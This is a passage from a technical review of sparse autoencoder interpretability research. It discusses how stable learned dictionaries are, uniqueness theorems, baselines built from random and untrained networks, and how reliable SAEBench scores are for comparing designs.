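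In another experiment, they started archetypal SAEs from random mixtures of the centers. The distance between runs fell to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. This is weaker evidence against the constraint, because a random mixture of thousands of centers lies close to their average and may be a poor place to start. Running k-means with a different seed for each SAE would be a fairer test.

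Cosine similarity can also exaggerate agreement when activations lie far from the origin. If two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are both shifted by the same vector of length 3, perpendicular to each, their similarity rises from 0 to 0.9, although the difference between them hasn't changed. The k-means centers for DINOv2 had an average similarity of 0.30, which fell to about zero when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues' paper describes a step that would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung did not find it in the public code.

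The critique covers only images from one class and one layer of one small language model, and it concerns only stability. Fel and colleagues also tested whether SAEs could separate the objects in collages. Archetypal SAEs identified the objects with about 95% accuracy, compared with about 82% for ordinary SAEs. Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the constraint has such benefits. An ordinary SAE with the k-means start would be a useful control in the collage test too.

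The percentage of shared latents can also rise because the dictionary shrinks. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a penalty on large weights. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, this raised the share of live latents that reappeared across seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But at k = 40 it also reduced the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to about 600. The paper suggests that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but does not test this.

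### When theory guarantees a unique dictionary

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, given enough data, two runs will agree if both reach the lowest possible loss and only one dictionary, ignoring the order of its latents, achieves that loss. If several dictionaries achieve it, neither more data nor good reconstruction can single one out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that reconstruction can be good even when the assumptions behind recovery fail.

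Several theorems give conditions under which the answer is unique. They differ in how closely language models are likely to meet them.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a tied SAE with one latent per feature has a unique solution if almost no features occur together and no two feature directions overlap positively. Language models are very unlikely to meet these conditions. SAEs usually need dozens of active latents per token, and at most 2d directions in d dimensions can avoid positive overlap with one another. For Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions, the second condition allows at most 1,536 features.

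Cui and colleagues also show that when several features are active, a tied SAE can output the wrong strengths even if its directions are correct. In their example, three features spaced 120° apart in a plane have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The features partly cancel, so the SAE outputs 0.3, 0 and 0.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) adopts the condition from classical sparse coding that any 2m decoder columns are linearly independent, where m is the number of latents active at once. This guarantees a unique code for a known dictionary, but not a unique dictionary. A dictionary with latents for "red", "triangle" and "red triangle" violates the condition for m = 2, because the "red triangle" column is a linear combination of the other two. Real SAEs that contain both a combination and its parts would have the same problem.

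Researchers can't feasibly check every set of columns in a large dictionary, so they often use simpler conditions, such as low overlap between every pair. Nelson and colleagues write that it is poorly understood whether SAE dictionaries satisfy such conditions. The pairwise condition is too strict. With 32,768 columns in 768 dimensions, some pairs must have an absolute similarity of at least 0.036, and the standard guarantee then covers at most 14 active latents. Other conditions allow more active latents but are harder to check.

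Chen and colleagues' recovery proof assumes that each activation is a sparse sum of features with non-negative strengths, along with further conditions. Many features of language models may fit this assumption approximately, but the curved concepts in the previous section do not.

Peng and colleagues prove that even a dictionary too small to hold every feature recovers the most common ones, provided that the sparsity is right, any two features sometimes occur apart, and feature strengths vary over their full range. The guarantee covers a feature only if it is common enough compared with all the omitted features combined, which is a demanding condition when there are many rare features. For example, if the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², a dictionary has to be four times as wide to guarantee twice as many features. In their simulations, dictionaries recovered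 far more features than the theorem guarantees.

Hierarchies violate this condition because "dog" never occurs without "animal". Peng and colleagues prove a version for hierarchies, but it guarantees recovery only of which inputs activate each feature, not of the feature's exact direction. Some of "animal" can be subtracted from the "dog" column if the "animal" latent fires more strongly to compensate. Two runs could therefore learn latents that fire on exactly the same inputs but fail a cosine similarity test.

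*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty must satisfy, without assuming anything about how the data arose. For example, no latent in such a dictionary fires only when another is active, which rules out separate latents for "animal" and "dog". As the dictionary grows, the optimal solution divides the data more finely, until every direction in the data has its own latent. Even perfect training would therefore give different features at different dictionary sizes.

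This may explain part of the conflict over dictionary size. As in the red triangle example, an L1 penalty favors latents that represent combinations, but a limit on the number of active latents does not favor them once the reconstruction is perfect. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs with a sparsity penalty, while Peng and colleagues used TopK and allowed more active latents in wider dictionaries. The teams also studied different kinds of models. Training both kinds of SAE at several widths on the same activations would show how much the sparsity rule contributes.

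## Comparison with random dictionaries and untrained networks

Repeated training cannot expose an error that every run makes. Researchers can look for such errors with a null control, in which they remove whatever a measure is supposed to detect and then measure again. If an SAE scores 0.9 on a test and a version that has learned nothing also scores 0.9, the score is no evidence of learning. If the second version scores 0.6, learning accounts for the other 0.3. The comparison works only if the control removes what it is supposed to. Researchers have tried removing learning from the SAE and, separately, from the network it analyzes.

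### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues found in a synthetic test that most SAE designs recovered under a tenth of the true features. They also trained three kinds of baseline SAE on language models, keeping one part of each SAE at or near random values. The frozen-decoder baseline keeps the decoder columns in their random starting directions and trains only the encoder. The frozen-encoder baseline keeps each latent's encoder row random and trains only its threshold and decoder column. The soft-frozen decoder baseline lets the decoder columns move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

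The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, dictionaries of 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. The team repeated them on layer 19 of the same model and on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 with an L0 of 160:

| | Full training | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
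| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The best baseline scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. The paper's abstract cites these results and concludes that the baselines match full training. But the figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matches full training on all three. The frozen decoder, which produced the probing score, does badly at causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder, which produced the editing score, does worse at probing.

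Some of the ties also come from tests that were unlikely to reveal a difference. In causal editing, an edit that does nothing would score 0 for changing the intended attribute and 1 for preserving the others, for an average of 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, every dictionary scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. Editing barely worked there with any dictionary, so these ties aren't evidence that learning makes no difference.

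Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across three random seeds. Fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, and in 41 of the 60 comparisons of one-latent probing and causal editing. The 30 comparisons include weaker versions of the baselines, which makes the fully trained SAEs look better. But tests with three seeds have little power, so a difference that isn't significant may still be real.

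### How much learning the baselines leave in

The soft-frozen decoder is the most successful baseline and also the least random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature direction lying within reach of any of the 73,728 columns is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That calculation is about an exact match. A column that must keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start r can still become

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

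where u is any direction of length one perpendicular to r. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random r typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature. Training can raise the column's cosine with that feature to about 0.6.

One such latent would still capture at most 36% of the feature's squared length, because it also adds its random part to the reconstruction. Ten latents with the same u and mutually perpendicular random parts could capture about 85%, because the random parts don't add up in any one direction. A soft-frozen SAE could therefore represent a feature well with a group of latents, even though no column points in its direction.

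Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. Putting those results next to the fully frozen decoder, with the same kind of random start, shows how much a small movement matters:

| Required cosine with the start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
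| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Probing and causal editing scores hardly change as the limit tightens from 0.8 to 0.95, which the team takes as evidence that the tests are insensitive to learning. The frozen-decoder results suggest otherwise for causal editing. Letting the columns move only to a cosine of 0.95 closes about three quarters of the gap between the frozen decoder and full training, and about 60% of the gap in explained variance. A small learned component therefore seems to account for most of the improvement over the frozen decoder.

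Probing doesn't improve when the decoder columns can move a little, because sparse probing uses only when and how strongly latents fire, which depends on the encoder. The interpretability score has the same limitation. Chanin (2026) demonstrated this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by shuffling the decoder columns of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent wrote another latent's direction. The probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857 and the interpretability score stayed at 0.790, but the causal editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

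Freezing the decoder is a poor null control for probing and interpretability because the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, which is all these tests detect. The frozen encoder is a better control, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, while the fully trained version of the same SAE design averaged 0.90. Its one-latent probing score of 0.64 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, since a few of 73,728 random directions will happen to line up with almost any concept.

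Chanin also tested an SAE with a random encoder and decoder and a threshold set to match the original's L0. It scored lower than the original on all six tests, with 0.744 for five-latent probing, 0.694 for interpretability and 0.291 for causal editing. Learning clearly helps, but the first two scores are high for a dictionary that has learned nothing. Someone who saw only the 0.744 might mistake it for a weak but meaningful SAE.

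*SAE-Audit* (2026) found a similar split in a study of clinical trials. When used to predict whether a trial would be completed, SAE latents were only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than a random dictionary, and the uncertainty interval for the difference included zero. The paper also compared the latents with 167 attributes that people had annotated in 1,000 trials. On these, the SAE's average F1 was 0.18 higher than the 0.22 for random directions. A mixture of information can help predict a broad outcome, but a latent has to isolate a specific attribute to match it.

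Korznikov and colleagues argue that even if groups of latents match features, single columns should too, because researchers label, steer and edit latents one at a time. A dictionary that is meaningful only in groups would be poorly suited to those uses. This is a fair argument against reading single latents of a soft-frozen SAE, but it doesn't show that fully trained latents have the same problem, because their columns can move freely during training. One JumpReLU SAE suggests that they might. Its explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, close to its final 0.86, while most columns were still near their random starting values.

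An earlier version of the paper concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The ICML 2026 abstract concludes instead that current metrics cannot confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features, a narrower claim that the evidence supports much better. The team recommends training all three baselines alongside any new design, with several seeds, and examining the gap between the design and the baselines on each test separately.

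### SAEs on untrained networks

Another null control is to train the SAE as usual, but on an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three untrained versions. The first was the model before its first training step. For the second, they replaced the weights in each trained matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. The third was made the same way but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output.

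The study also included a control that was expected to fail. It used the trained model but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, so two occurrences of "paper" had unrelated embeddings.

For the interpretability scores, a language model judged whether marked tokens in a passage fit a latent's description. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and untrained versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The untrained versions also resembled the trained model more than the control on reconstruction measures. The gap in interpretability between trained and untrained versions was larger in the smallest models. This agrees with a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic researchers found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

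Heap and colleagues propose that a random network can give interpretable latents because the text itself is sparse and random weights preserve its structure. Suppose the input is a sum of a few feature directions, x = Dz, where z is sparse. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives WDz, which has the same sparse code z and a new dictionary WD. An SAE could recover z about as well from WDz as from x.

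Heap and colleagues also suggest that random networks create sparse structure of their own. To test this, they passed synthetic data through a small random network and trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs. SAEs trained on the inputs needed far fewer active latents for data built from sparse features than for Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. The difference was much smaller for the outputs, which suggests that the random network had made even the noise look fairly sparse. Passing pretrained word vectors through such a network also made them easier to encode sparsely. They leave open which explanation matters more in the untrained language models.

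The control whose interpretability scores collapsed kept all the trained weights and removed only the link between a token and its embedding. In the randomized models, each token still enters as the same vector every time. Consistent token identity therefore seems to be enough for a good score. The latents that the paper lists for random models fit this explanation. One fires on "small", another on "tasks", and another on "Stark", whether in Starkville, Tony Stark or "Stark Raving Solutions".

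Such latents are easy to describe and predict. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about the results, one commenter said this probably explains the similar scores, while another blamed the evaluation method rather than the SAEs. The thread also quotes Anthropic's 2023 report on its random one-layer model, in which many features fired on a single token and the researchers could not make much sense of the others.

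Heap and colleagues measured the difference with token entropy, which is low if a latent fires on one token and high if its activity is spread over many. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomized models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The failing control had high entropy at every layer, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of meaning. The trained model was distinctive in having latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. In the randomized models, latents that fired on more tokens were usually harder to explain.

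Tests with known answers can also distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess-playing models, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained networks. They suggest that language is different because a word's rarity is already related to its meaning, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare.

The random network does carry the token's identity, so the latent for "Stark" is not an artifact of the SAE. But the experiment shows that a high average score is not evidence that the network learned the concept in training. The paper's first title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, emphasized the tool, and the new title emphasizes the metrics. The evidence comes from a single family of language models and 100 latents per SAE, and Heap and colleagues do not claim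 that SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks.

### Which benchmark scores can rank designs

Even a test that does detect learning may be too noisy to compare two designs. Chanin checked six of SAEBench's tests for this, starting with how much a score changes when the same SAE takes the same test with a different random seed. From five runs on a public SAE with about 65,000 latents, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before the difference is reliable:

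| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

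SAEBench later added a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, called sae-probes. With the older version, a gap of 0.03, like the one between full training and the frozen decoder, would be too small to trust from one run. A trained SAE may therefore tie with a baseline because the test is noisy, even if learning made a difference.

A good score should also rise as an SAE trains. Chanin followed two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B through 1.5 billion tokens of training. Reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, interpretability and RAVEL's main score improved. Targeted probe perturbation got worse in all four SAEs when the test deleted 50 or more latents. Spurious correlation removal got worse in both BatchTopK SAEs even at the usual setting of 10 latents.

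Chanin then used synthetic data to test whether scores follow true quality, which he measured by how closely decoder columns match the known features. Across 35 SAEs, sparse probing scores had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with true quality on concepts that the dictionaries had room to represent at least partly. For targeted probe perturbation at its usual setting, the correlation was about zero. For spurious correlation removal, it was 0.65 with 10 latents deleted and −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 deleted, an ideal SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin advises against using either of the last two tests.

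Chanin's audit weakens some of the evidence for particular designs. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five SAEBench tests, two of which were spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Their lead in causal editing and sparse probing is more credible, and Chanin did not audit the absorption test. The claim that aligned training helps separate concepts relied only on spurious correlation removal. The audit may also explain why spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation favored different settings for balanced Matryoshka SAEs.

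Small design changes are even harder to judge. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds each, and computed 34 scores. Only seven reliably distinguished the variants: three measures of reconstruction, the share of live latents, two versions of sae-probes and RAVEL's main score. Most scores ranked very different SAEs in broadly the same order, with an average correlation of 0.44, but the average was 0.08 for the four similar variants. These results come from one language model, and three seeds are the minimum for separating a variant's effect from chance.

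Reconstruction was the steadiest measure, but an SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong features. Sae-probes is the most reliable of the other measures, but its score stayed at 0.881 after Chanin shuffled the decoder, so it doesn't test decoder directions. A researcher who plans to steer a model with those directions needs a test that uses them. Of the scores Chanin recommends besides reconstruction, only RAVEL's uses them, and SAEBench supplies RAVEL data only for Gemma-2-2B.
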